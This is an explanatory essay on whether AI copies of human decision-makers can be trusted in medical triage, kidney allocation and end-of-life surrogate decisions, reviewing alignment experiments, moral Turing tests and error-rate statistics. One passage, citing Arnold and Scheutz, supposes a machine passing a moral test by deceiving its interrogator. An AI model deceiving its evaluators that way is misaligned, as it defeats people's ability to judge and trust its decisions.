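GPT-4's two scores for direct answers add up to 100, as they would if it made the same choices whatever its target. Those choices were high on the attribute in about 86% of cases. The structured method helped a great deal with low targets, but GPT-4o still missed almost a third of them.

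A machine that fails to match a person's low score on a moral value is sometimes better than that person. Someone who scores low on fairness, as Hu and colleagues define it, may favour friends, members of their own group or people of high status. If a machine told to copy that person treats everyone alike, this counts as an error in the test. A hospital that looked only at the average score would not know whether a lower score came from a machine that was bad at copying or from one that was fairer than the person it was told to copy.

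More capable models have not clearly solved the problem. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-5 and GPT-4 with an older kind of system based on past cases. All three chose insurance plans for three invented people, one who avoided risk, one who welcomed it and one in between. The systems matched their targets about equally well, though the older one did slightly better for the person in between. A small neural network had generated the risk level for each plan, so this test also contained no decisions by the people being modelled.

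### Would medics hand over the decision?

The programme has published some results for its last step. McVay and colleagues worked with military medical staff from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics. The participants first took the attribute assessment, which covered merit, affiliation, how much the medic prioritised personal safety, and whether the medic would search for more casualties or stay with current ones. They then saw decisions by machines tuned to be close to their own attributes, others tuned to be far from them, and an untuned baseline, and rated how much they trusted each.

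When 64 participants had to choose between an aligned machine and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. They also tended to trust more closely aligned machines more, but the relationship was weak. When the machines matched several attributes at once, the correlation was 0.23, so alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), a journal paper, also links alignment to both trust and delegation.

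The 85% means that medics preferred one machine to another, and a medic who would never let either of them treat a patient still had to pick one. Kitware's accounts differ on what such figures measure. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* gives the goal of the programme's second phase, which began in April 2025 and covers cyber security, as raising the preference for aligned machines over baseline ones from 60% to 85%. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the same figures as the share of human decisions that people delegate to AI. The experiment with the medics measured preference, although a hospital would care far more about delegation.

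A related British trial did not tell participants that they were judging a machine. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes exercises at two military sites in October 2025. Medics answered questions such as whether they would treat an injured attacker or the victim first. They then reviewed the decisions of a "lead medic" and said whether they would delegate to him. The researchers revealed only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI. Dstl has announced no figures. Concealing the AI keeps people's general reluctance to let machines decide from affecting their answers, which makes it easier to see the effect of the decisions themselves. However, a good result would not show that medics would accept the machine once they knew what it was.

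The experiments also differ from the hospital's situation in who the machine resembles. The medics chose between machines by how closely each resembled the medics themselves. The hospital's machine resembles the retiring member, but her colleagues and the hospital's board would be delegating to it. A committee member who had argued with her for ten years might well prefer the baseline.

People also trust a machine more when it agrees with them, for reasons that have little to do with its quality. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when these matched their own judgements. Still, *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* points out that favouring verdicts that fit one's beliefs can sometimes be a reasonable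 way to handle information. If a medic is usually right, a machine that agrees with her is more likely to be right too. But testing the machine by its agreement with her can't detect mistakes they share.

### Good scores, bad decisions

A machine can share a medic's priorities and still treat the wrong patient because it misreads the injuries. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that the decision to delegate should depend on how accurate the machine's beliefs are, what actions are available to it, and how closely its values match the person's. Trusting a machine with any problem at all would require an almost perfect match in values and complete confidence in its beliefs, and people rarely have reason for such confidence.

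Suppose that in 90 of 100 cases the medic wants to treat whoever is worse hurt, and in the other 10 the injuries are equal and she wants to treat the blameless patient. One machine applies the same priorities as she does but misjudges who is worse hurt in 20% of the 90 cases, so it goes against her wishes 18 times. Another machine applies the opposite priority on blame, so it goes against her wishes in all 10 equal cases, but it misjudges the injuries in only 5% of the other 90. Its total is about 14 or 15. An attribute test that used only equal injuries would rank the first machine higher, even though it goes against her wishes more often.

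Professionals who read a record of decisions may not catch this kind of mistake. If the machine misses a casualty's internal bleeding and the record describes him as stable, treating him last will look sensible. The reviewers would need to know his true condition to find the mistake. Simulated patients make this possible because the researchers who created them know what is wrong with each one.

The medic's priorities may be objectionable. If she favours her own unit, a machine tuned to do the same gets a higher alignment score, and she may be more willing to delegate to it. The programme's researchers can reply that they are studying how such attributes affect trust, and that a machine built for real use need not copy all of them. In the UK trial, the question about affiliation concerned patients with comparable injuries, so favouring one of them would not leave a more badly injured person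 waiting. But a machine that learns this preference from close cases could apply it when the injuries are unequal. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which medics treat the wounded, so some departures from medical need are fairly clearly wrong, even in a field where experts often disagree.

*From Talk to Triage* argues that AI systems should be able to adapt to different users, tasks and settings rather than all be aligned with one universal set of values. That is compatible with refusing to copy a person's use of some attributes. The hospital could let the machine weigh waiting time against dependents as the member did, within limits the committee agreed, but forbid it to use race at all. The hospital would then be testing the machine against a moral standard as well as against her decisions, and a low score for matching her use of race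 would count as a success.

### The moral Turing test

An older proposal is meant to avoid choosing a standard. In Alan Turing's test, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator can't tell which is which. Allen, Varner and Zinser (2000), in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*, considered a version limited to conversation about morality. People who disagree about moral theory could still agree on whether a machine had passed.

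Allen and colleagues pointed out that a test based on conversation rewards the ability to explain moral judgements, while some philosophers think that what an agent does matters more than how well it explains itself. The interrogator could instead compare descriptions of what a person and a machine did, with any clues to their identity removed. But then a machine might fail because it behaved noticeably better than the person. Allen and colleagues therefore suggested a version in which the interrogator says which of the two behaved less morally. The machine passes if the interrogator doesn't pick it more often than the person. Even this test could be too easy to pass, because a machine might do some terrible things and make up for them by behaving well otherwise, and because we may want machines to behave better than the average person.

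In *Against the Moral Turing Test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) object to basing the test on imitation at all. A machine could pass by deceiving the interrogator or by giving poor reasons that sound good, and the test doesn't reward it for doing better than a person, even if it could. They would rather have designers build systems whose reasoning people can inspect and verify. One reply is that a long enough series of well-chosen questions would expose a machine that only sounded moral. This reply may have been more convincing before language models, which can discuss ethics fluently at any length.

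*Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni et al., 2024) reports a version of the test on GPT-4. A representative sample of 299 US adults read pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong, one by a person and one by GPT-4. Before they knew that a machine had written any of the passages, they rated GPT-4's higher on almost every quality, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. The researchers then told them that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it, which they did more often than chance would explain. GPT-4 therefore did well on the comparative test but failed the original one. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's passages partly because they seemed better than the human ones.

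Later studies have found similar results. *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the ethicist who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. In *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024), 230 people judged human and machine answers to moral scenarios. They tended to prefer the machines' answers, but were less likely to agree with an answer if they believed a machine had written it.

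These ratings measure how good the writing seems to readers, which is what worries Arnold and Scheutz. A machine that writes persuasively could earn high ratings even for a bad decision. The experiments also compared GPT models with people in general or with one columnist, whereas the hospital wants to know whether its machine resembles the person whose decisions it was trained on.

The hospital could adapt the test by showing the member's colleagues some of her decisions and some of the machine's, with the names removed, and asking which were hers. If they couldn't tell, that would suggest the machine is a good copy only if they can tell her decisions from those of other committee members. The hospital should check this first by mixing in another member's decisions and seeing whether her colleagues can pick them out.

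### What each test measures

| Test | What it measures | How an unsuitable machine could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on held-back cases | Fidelity | It copies the person's consistent faults |
| Attribute alignment score | Whether the machine and the person have similar average tendencies | It reaches the same averages through different decisions |
| Blinded delegation | Which decision-maker professionals would choose | It shares the professionals' blind spots |
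| Original moral Turing test | Whether people can tell the machine from a person | It imitates a person's ordinary failings |
| Comparative moral Turing test | Whether its conduct or reasoning seems as good as a person's | It argues well for bad decisions |
| Inspection of reasons | Whether good reasons produced the decision | It reasons well from false information |

The last test is the hardest to carry out, because the reasons a machine gives may not be the ones that produced its choice. Hu and colleagues ran the model ten times and decided by a vote among the runs. The system then picked an explanation at random from the runs that had reached the winning answer, so the explanation could be eloquent and correct but still describe only one run, not the vote. Chen and colleagues tested a structured method that lets reviewers see which facts the system considered and how much weight it gave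 to each. Reviewers can also change a weight and check that the decision changes as it should. But a language model supplied those weights, and the researchers found that scoring the facts and filtering out irrelevant ones most needed improvement.

The hospital could combine these tests, for instance by measuring fidelity on held-back cases and asking professionals to review the ones where the machine and the member disagreed. If several professionals thought the machine's decision was better in half of those cases, the disagreements would be much less worrying than if they thought it was worse in all of them. Reviewers should also look at a sample of the cases where the two agreed, since any faults they share would appear there.

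### Testing for rare, grave errors

People who disagree about close decisions can still agree that certain acts are unacceptable. A medic should not use the last tourniquet on a casualty who is already dead, and a committee should not choose recipients by race or waste a usable kidney. Before testing, the hospital could ask a varied group of experts to list the errors that none of them would accept. It could then look for those errors in the machine's decisions without settling whether dependents matter more than waiting time.

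Very serious errors may also be very rare, which makes them hard to detect by testing. Suppose the hospital tests the machine on 300 cases and finds no grave errors. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The hospital can therefore say with roughly 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. At a rate just under 1%, a machine that decided 1,000 cases a year would still make nearly ten grave errors annually.

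If n independent trials produce no errors, the highest error rate that fits the results at 95% confidence is about 3/n. The table gives examples.

| Cases tested, with no grave errors | Highest rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 62 | about 4.7% |
| 200 | about 1.5% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The first two rows correspond to the sizes of the original and expanded triage datasets, so even a perfect result on either would be weak evidence about rare disasters. If the machine makes one grave error, the number of cases the hospital would need to support a rate below 1% rises to a total of about 474, with no other grave errors among them.

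These figures hold only if the trials are independent and the test cases resemble the real ones. If engineers produced 300 cases by changing the names and ages in ten basic scenarios, the machine might handle all the versions of each scenario in the same way. The test would then be worth little more than ten trials, which could show only that the rate is below about 26%. If the engineers retrained the machine or replaced the language model inside it, the old results might no longer apply, and they would have to repeat the tests.

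Random sampling also wastes most of the test on ordinary cases. If one case in 1,000 is a particular kind of emergency, a random test of 300 cases has only about a 26% chance of including any. The hospital could instead create 300 different emergencies of that kind. If the machine made no grave errors in them, its rate of grave errors in such emergencies would probably be below 1%, which amounts to fewer than one in every 100,000 cases overall. Kitware's researchers already use a physiology simulator to generate patients with varied bodies, vital signs and injuries, so large numbers of cases are easy to produce. The simulated emergencies would still have to resemble real ones, and someone would have to think of each kind of emergency before it could be tested.

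Checking the results would take more work. If an expert needed two minutes to decide whether each of 30,000 decisions contained a grave error, the job would take 1,000 hours. Software could check for some errors, such as an unused kidney or a choice that changes when only the patient's race is changed. Experts would still have to look for errors that nobody had thought to list, and they might miss some when tired.

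The hospital could also pay people to search, as a dishonest clinic might, for cases that make the machine fail. This is often the quickest way to find a problem, and one clear failure may be enough to reject the machine. The hospital needs these searches to find out how badly the machine can fail, but it can't calculate an error rate from a search that finds nothing, because the searchers chose the cases and may have missed the dangerous ones. To estimate how often the machine fails in normal use, the hospital also needs random tests.

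The hospital should put the member through the same kind of test where it can. She has probably made some grave errors too, and a hospital that demanded proof of a 1-in-10,000 rate of such errors from the machine might be setting a standard no person has ever been shown to meet. Her record of several hundred decisions is too small to show that she meets it. But her colleagues have also heard her explain herself, seen her refuse to do things, and watched her notice and correct a mistake. If the machine lacks that kind of history, it may need many more test cases than she would to earn the same confidence.

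## Could a copy decide for a patient who can no longer decide?

Suppose the committee member has a severe stroke a few years after she retires. A ventilator is keeping her alive. With a permanent breathing tube and a feeding tube, she may live for years, but she will probably never speak again. If the doctors withdraw treatment, she will die within days. She can't tell them what she wants, and she left no written instructions.

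The usual rule for such cases is substituted judgement, under which whoever decides for her should choose as she would have. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, describe this as a way of respecting the autonomy she had before the stroke. If nobody can tell what she would have wanted, the decision-maker chooses whatever seems to be in her best interests.

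The case for a copy is strongest when a patient can no longer decide. Under substituted judgement, the right decision is by definition the one the patient would have made, so the standard for the copy is how closely it matches her. By contrast, when the machine was allocating kidneys, a match with the member did not prove that a choice was good, because the member might have chosen badly. If the patient would have given up years of life because she dreaded depending on other people, that decision stands even though her doctors may think it unwise, because the life is hers. The rule matters most when medicine alone can't settle the question. As Earp and colleagues point out, if one treatment were clearly best, doctors could simply give it.

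The machine trained on her kidney decisions would be little help here, because it learned how she chose between strangers. Someone who always favoured the patient with the most years to gain might not want to live extra years on a ventilator herself.

Even with better evidence, "as she would have decided" could mean the choice she would actually have made or the choice that best fits her deeper values. Suppose she was so afraid of needles that she always refused injections. A perfect copy of her behaviour would refuse a drip that could save her. Earp and colleagues, responding to a question from the philosopher Schwan, say that a machine should look for the treatment that fits her deeper values and ignore the fear. Most people would probably want that from a stand-in, but it brings back the problem that engineers can't separate a person's values from their mistakes using only their choices.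 Tests can also mislead, because researchers can easily compare a machine's prediction with what people say they would choose, but not with their deeper values.

### How well do relatives predict?

The bioethicist David Wendler, in an article by Stacey Kusterbeck, estimates that someone other than the patient makes more than 75% of end-of-life decisions. Only about 20% of people have named a surrogate, a person to decide for them. For everyone else, clinicians turn to the next of kin in a legal order of priority. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (2024) describes a typical case in which a woman has been on a ventilator for almost a week and her kidneys are starting to fail. Her children must decide about dialysis, and they try to remember any conversation that would show what she would want.

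Researchers can test surrogates' accuracy by describing medical situations to people who can still decide, asking which treatments they would want, and asking their relatives to predict the answers. The best-known figure, from a 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, is that surrogates predict correctly 68% of the time. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), even close relatives rarely do better.

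So if the committee member's daughter is like most surrogates, she has about a one in three chance of getting her mother's wishes wrong. She may also find the task very distressing, since she could feel solely responsible for a guess that her mother's life depends on. Some patients have no surrogate at all.

### From other people's answers to the patient's own

In 2014, Annette Rid and Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey many people about the treatments they would want in various situations, and record facts such as age, sex and religion. A statistical model would then find how these facts relate to preferences. If 72% of surveyed women with the patient's background would refuse a ventilator after a severe stroke, the model would predict with 72% confidence that she would refuse.

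Critics objected that this would not respect her as an individual, even if the predictions were accurate. She might be one of the 28%, and the calculation reflects none of her own reasons or values. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* raises the practical worry that a model trained on a whole population may misrepresent people whose values are in the minority, and suggests that models of individual patients would do much better.

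Earp and colleagues responded in 2024 with *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, which proposes a machine called the P4. It would be a large language model fine-tuned on material by or about one patient, such as emails, blog posts, health records, interviews and questionnaires. Doctors would describe the patient's condition to this digital twin and use it only to predict which treatment the patient would prefer.

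Critics were especially doubtful about social media, where people often present a flattering version of themselves. Earp and colleagues reply that people also do this in formal conversations about future care, for instance by stressing family or religion more than they would in private. They propose letting people choose in advance which material to include, and leaving out social media if the patient objected.

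A newer version relies less on old messages. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a page from the medical school in Singapore where some of the developers work, describes a language model that learns from a person's responses to structured scenarios. The model tracks how much the person cares about things like longevity, comfort, independence and being a burden, and how those priorities shift between situations. It then suggests a treatment and shows which values led to the suggestion.

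### What have the tests shown?

The largest of these tests did not use a language model. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss people in a European survey of health and ageing to try to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. Two of the researchers, Starke and Jox, had earlier argued that a P4 would not respect patients' autonomy.

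The researchers trained three models. One used only demographic facts, one used information a hospital would probably have in its electronic records, and one added more detail about the person's own preferences. They split the participants into five groups and tested the models on each group after training them on the other four. The best average accuracy was 70.6%. All three models predicted participants' answers better than the participants' partners did.

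Even the demographic model beat the partners, so a machine can evidently do better than someone close to the person without intimate knowledge of them, at least on this question. In the kidney experiments, too, most of the accuracy came from what people commonly prefer. But the models learned from many people how to interpret the facts about each one, rather than learning how one person decides. They also predicted answers to only one question, about an imagined emergency.

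An accuracy figure of about 70% also doesn't show which mistakes the machine makes. Suppose 70 of 100 patients want CPR. A machine that always answers yes is right 70 times, and 30 people get CPR against their wishes. A machine that is right for 70% of those who want CPR and 70% of those who don't has the same accuracy, but it denies CPR to 21 people who wanted it and gives it to nine who didn't. A hospital choosing between them would need to know this, because many people would think it much worse to let someone die who wanted to live than to attempt an unwanted resuscitation, though some patients would strongly disagree.

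Cheng and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, asked GPT-4 to predict some of a patient's answers from others. Its average accuracy was 70.5%. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, and then levelled off. GPT-4 also did better on questions where the options differed more clearly. But GPT-4 is an old model, and the patients were synthetic, so the results show only that GPT-4 could pick up part of an artificial pattern of choices.

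In a test closer to the member's situation, researchers could train a model on each real patient's answers to medical dilemmas. Suppose they did this with 12 pairs of patients and surrogates, and the model made five predictions for each patient, getting 49 of the 60 right (81.7%). That would be almost 14 percentage points above the usual figure for surrogates, a considerable improvement if it held up in larger studies.

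Twelve pairs are too few to tell. If all 60 predictions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 70% to 89%. But one patient's answers tend to be related. Someone who puts comfort first will do so in several dilemmas, and a model that has learned this preference will get them all right. In the worst case, 60 answers from 12 people provide no more information than 12 answers would, and the interval would run from about 53% to 95%.

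The usual 68% figure for surrogates also comes from other patients and other questions, so the fair comparison is with surrogates answering the same dilemmas. Even that comparison would be unreliable with only 12 pairs. If the machine and the surrogates were equally good and there were no ties, one or the other would still do better in at least nine of the 12 pairs about 15% of the time.

Such a study can show that the method is workable and that a few answers from a real person may contain enough information to predict others. But 12 patients may include only one or two with unusual values, too few to show how the model would do with such people. Every patient in the study would also have a surrogate, so it would not test the machine on patients without one, who may need it most.

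NUS Medicine reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype of its P4, but doesn't say how many people took part or what kind of decisions they made. People's own inconsistency also limits all these figures, as it did in the kidney studies.

### Does the machine add anything to the evidence?

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a P4 would not be useful even if it worked as intended. Its developers want its predictions to be accurate and based on evidence about the individual. She thinks it can meet both aims only if the patient left relevant evidence, in which case people could examine that evidence directly.

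Marchegiani gives the example of Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. With life support she might survive, but she would be completely paralysed. A month before the crash, she told a close friend in a long online chat that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed and attached to a machine. A P4 trained on her messages might correctly predict that she would refuse life support. But her family would learn more from the chat itself, including when she wrote it, to whom, and how serious she was. Marchegiani says that fine-tuning removes these details.

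Suppose Alice never wrote anything about illness, death or religion. The P4 will still produce an answer, but it will base that answer on patterns in other people's writing, which makes it in effect a population-based predictor. It is also misleading, because her family may believe the answer came from her, especially if the machine imitates her way of writing.

In the third version, which Marchegiani considers the most realistic, the evidence conflicts. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that taught that withdrawing life support is a sin, and she often repeated this to her family. Recently she told a friend that she had begun to doubt it but still expressed the old view at home because she feared being judged. A model trained on everything she wrote would probably favour what she said most often, even though the few messages to her friend were more honest.

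Marchegiani would build a search tool instead, which she calls a Patient Preference Retriever. It would find passages in the patient's messages that are relevant to the decision, sort them into those for and against treatment, and show each one word for word with its date and source. The family and doctors would interpret them. She admits that this is worse for privacy, since a search of someone's messages could expose an affair or a friend's secret.

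Earp and colleagues published their defence a month before her paper, so they weren't replying to her, but they address a similar complaint by Starke and Jox, that a fine-tuned model may revert to the views most common in its original training. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem, since engineers can adjust how strongly the patient's own material changes the model and test whether this works. They also want families and doctors to treat the P4 as one more source of information. Its output could even include reasons, such as an email from 1990 in which the patient said he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke.

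That example supports Marchegiani's position at least as much. Once the family has the email, they hardly need the prediction. And since language models sometimes invent things, someone would have to check that the email exists.

Her dilemma is weaker when there is some evidence of what the patient wanted, but not enough to settle the case. Suppose the committee member had answered 40 dilemmas about her own care before her stroke, none of which involved both a breathing tube and the loss of speech. No single answer would settle her case, but together they might show a consistent pattern, such as accepting almost any physical disability as long as she could still talk to her family. In the kidney test, a small neural network used 20 of a person's choices to predict 82% of their other choices, even though the pairs of patients were different. A search tool would return the 40 answers and leave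 her exhausted daughter to find the pattern. A copy's prediction would be based on the member's own choices, not just on statistics about people like her.

Marchegiani's objection is therefore strongest against a P4 trained on old emails and social media, and much weaker against one trained on answers to dilemmas. Engineers can also repair some of the faults she describes, for example by including the date and recipient of each message in the training material, though the model might not learn to use them well. Her search tool also depends on interpretation. In her illustration, it lists Alice's registration as an organ donor among the evidence against life-sustaining treatment, but plenty of people who want to be kept alive are also willing to donate their organs if they die. A combined system could show the passages or answers behind each prediction, and make no prediction when it found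 too few.

Marchegiani also replies that if patients must prepare material in advance, they might as well write an advance directive, a document stating which treatments they would want. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of campaigns to get people to write directives have had little success. They cite a 2021 review by Morrison and colleagues that found no evidence that planning ahead made people more likely to get the care they wanted. Directives also often fail to cover the situation that arises, whereas a model could extend a person's answers to a new situation. But people who never get round to writing a directive may not get round to answering 40 dilemmas either, so this version of the P4 could miss many of the patients it was meant to help.

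### Is a prediction a choice?

The bioethicist Annoni objects that even a perfect prediction would not respect a patient's autonomy. As Marchegiani summarises the argument, autonomy involves taking part in a decision as well as getting the right result, and a preference counts only if the patient expressed it through some act of self-determination. Signing an advance directive is such an act, but merely having a disposition that a machine can detect is not. Similarly, someone might be disposed to give money to a charity, but a bank that correctly predicted this would still not be entitled to send the money without being told to.

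Earp and colleagues accept that autonomy depends partly on how a decision is made. They reply that a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) draws on what the patient said and did, and so keeps a connection to her values that a demographic prediction lacks. Annoni finds this unconvincing, because most of what people say and do was never meant as a decision about their medical care.

The objection seems right that a prediction of someone's choice is not her choice, but this is equally true of a relative's guess. If the member's daughter says that her mother would refuse the tube, her mother still has not refused it. The bank can leave the money where it is until the customer decides, but the doctors can't wait for the member to decide. They have to treat her or stop, so the decision has to be made without her. A decision that follows her values may not amount to self-determination,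 but it is surely closer to it than one that ignores them.

A patient who can still decide can also turn the machine's predictions into her own choices. Ballantyne and Style, commenting on the P4, suggested using it to draft an advance directive, which the patient would then correct and approve. The final document would be her own decision, and the machine would only have saved her some work. She could also state in advance that she wants a P4 consulted, and Earp and colleagues say that doctors should then normally use it. In that case she would have chosen the machine's role, although she would not have approved each of its answers.

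Many people seem to like the idea. In a survey reported in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025), 78.9% of 1,169 people supported including a preference predictor in decisions about them if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% opposed it. In another study, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates were in favour. The other five thought decisions should follow the patient's best interests, so more accurate predictions of the patient's preferences would not answer their objection.

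### What if the patient would have changed her mind?

People's wishes about treatment can change, sometimes for reasons nobody could have foreseen. A healthy person may think life in a wheelchair would be unbearable, then find after an accident that it isn't. Two critics of the P4, Herington and Kluger, point out that patients often predict their own future preferences poorly. Another critic, Bishop, argues that a model built on past data can't allow for experiences such as a spiritual awakening.

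Suppose 30% of patients would change their answer to a yes-or-no question between the day they gave it and the day it mattered, and nothing in the record could show which patients they were. A machine that reproduced every original answer would then be right only 70% of the time. If the changes were unrelated to the machine's or the surrogates' errors, a machine that matched 81.7% of the original answers would be right about 63% of the time, and surrogates who matched 68% would be right about 57% of the time. The machine's lead would shrink from almost 14 points to less than six.

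Earp and colleagues reply that the problem isn't unique to machines. A relative also relies on memories of what the patient used to say, and an advance directive may be many years old. A P4 could use material from the weeks before the patient lost capacity, when the relative might not have seen her at all. This is a good answer for changes that show up in such material, but a stroke comes without warning, and the change that matters may be one that only illness would cause. A daughter who visited every day might have noticed some of it in her mother's face or voice, which written records don't contain.

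A person could guard against some of this by setting limits in advance, such as telling doctors to ignore the copy if she had not updated it for two years. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents that would represent people's values in planning future care. They conclude that designers need to provide accountability and oversight over when such an agent starts and stops acting, and warn that users may expect too much of it.

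### Mistakes that nobody can see

People disagreed about the right answer in the kidney cases, whereas here there may well be a right answer, but doctors can seldom find out whether they got it. Earp and colleagues point out that often no record shows what the patient wanted, and she can't be asked. They add that she dies if the doctors withdraw treatment, and that if she recovers, her illness may have changed her so much that she no longer gives the answer she would have given before.

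They reply that this is true of every method, including asking the family, so it is no reason to prefer one to another. Researchers can still compare methods by testing them on people who can answer. They can also study patients who are likely to lose capacity soon. They would predict each patient's choice from earlier data, ask the patient directly, and ask again if the patient recovers. Such studies would be a much better test than a survey of healthy people, though they would leave out anyone whose illness came on suddenly.

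The reply is fair as a point about choosing a method, but missing feedback is a particular problem for a machine that engineers keep improving. If they corrected it using only patients' complaints, they would learn about some patients who were treated against their wishes, but not about those who died because the machine wrongly predicted that they would refuse treatment. Their corrections would gradually make the machine too ready to recommend withdrawing treatment.

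### What should a family do with a prediction?

Earp and colleagues propose that families and doctors remain responsible for the decision and weigh a P4's prediction with everything else they know. Suppose the member's daughter is right 68% of the time and the machine 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on about 57% of yes-or-no questions, and they will be right in 83% of those cases. Their agreement could comfort someone who is afraid of getting the decision wrong.

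When the daughter and the machine disagree, the machine will be right only about 52% of the time, so she has almost no reason to change her mind. A machine with 82% accuracy would be right in about two-thirds of disagreements, and she would have to take its answer more seriously. In practice, the daughter's and the machine's errors are probably related, since both a family and a machine may wrongly predict what a patient with unusual wishes would want. In that case, their agreement would be less reassuring than one would conclude from these numbers.

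Some critics fear that a relative who disagreed with the machine would feel obliged to prove it wrong, or that doctors would side with it against the family. Earp and colleagues answer that relatives already have to explain themselves when they disagree with doctors, and could choose not to consult a P4. They also think that disagreeing with the P4 could help a relative notice that her own wishes or finances were influencing her. It could just as well add to her distress, and they accept that only tests with real families will show which is more common.

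No hospital appears to be using such a system to make decisions for patients, so doctors treating someone like the committee member would still have to ask her daughter. In March 2025, Refolo and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet developed a working prototype for clinical practice. In April 2026, Earp and colleagues said they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of their language-model version. NUS Medicine describes its P4 as an early prototype that it is extending into a proof of concept.

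## Would a faithful copy have the person's authority, and who would answer for it?

Before her stroke, the committee member could have told her doctors to follow a copy's prediction if she ever became unable to decide. She had the right to accept or refuse treatment, so she could also choose who or what would speak for her. She couldn't have passed her committee seat to a copy, because she had no right to choose who would take it.

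### Deciding for yourself and deciding for others

A patient has authority over her own body without anyone appointing her. She can extend it by consent, for example by naming her sister as her surrogate or asking her doctors to consult a machine. Her consent carries less weight if she doesn't understand roughly how the machine works and where it fails, and she can't withdraw it once she has lost the ability to decide. But if she knew the risks and accepted them, a wrong prediction mainly harms her.

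A judge, an army officer or a committee member makes decisions about other people with authority that someone else granted on certain conditions. A hospital's rules, for example, might cover who can serve on a committee, when a member must step aside because she knows a patient, and who can remove her. She holds her authority for the patients' benefit. Under an old legal maxim, someone with delegated power may not delegate it again, though laws and rules can make exceptions.

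Even if the member had a twin sister who would vote exactly as she does in every case, the sister would have no right to vote in her place. It's hard to see how the same likeness could give a machine that right. Likeness can be a good reason to appoint someone, as when a board picks a successor who shares the retiring member's views, but the successor's right to vote comes from the appointment.

### Whose consent would be enough?

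The member might agree to let the hospital copy her. Her agreement matters most if the machine carries her name, because people would then credit her with decisions she never made. A fair contract would let her inspect the machine's decisions and withdraw her name if she disagreed with them. It's less clear that the hospital would need her permission if it left her name off. She made the decisions the machine was trained on as part of her job, and her successors may study them too.

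The member can only transfer what belongs to her, whatever she signs. She holds her power on the hospital's behalf, so she can't give it away, just as a tenant can't sell the house she rents.

The patients could consent instead, but every kidney decision affects several of them. If 90% of patients would accept the machine and each decided independently, both patients in a pair would accept it 81% of the time, and all nine candidates for one kidney would accept it only 39% of the time. The hospital could get everyone's signature by making it a condition of staying on the waiting list, but a patient who signs because the alternative is no kidney has not agreed freely.

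In private arbitration, a copy's authority could come from the consent of the parties. Two companies in a dispute can choose their own arbitrator and agree in advance to accept the result, so they could choose a copy of a retired judge they both respect. A criminal court is different because its power over a defendant doesn't depend on his consent, and the victim and the public also have an interest in the outcome.

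The people who control a public office would have to change its rules before a machine could have the office's authority. A legislature or health authority could debate this openly and then give a machine a vote. The machine would then have legal authority whether or not it resembled the member. The hospital's board might not be able to do this by itself if national law determines who may allocate organs.

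### Can a machine stand behind a judgement?

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2021) gives a reason not to appoint such a machine. He imagines Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. With treatment, Zack would probably live another ten years in worse health. Without it, he would almost certainly die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethicists would advise. He does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

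Sparrow thinks Adam has hardly thought at all. He compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who follows a mechanic's advice about his car. Brian and Charles act sensibly, because anyone competent could solve those problems for them. But a moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it. If Adam later comes to believe the choice was wrong, the remorse will be his, and he can't pass it to the app.

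Sparrow, drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, argues that we take some people's moral views seriously because of the lives they have led and because they speak knowing that others may hold them responsible. The same words deserve no attention from someone who says them glibly. In Sparrow's example, a sentiment that is profound from a moral exemplar is banal when printed on a tea towel. On this account, a machine has no life that could give its words moral authority, and no face or body through which we could tell real remorse from an imitation.

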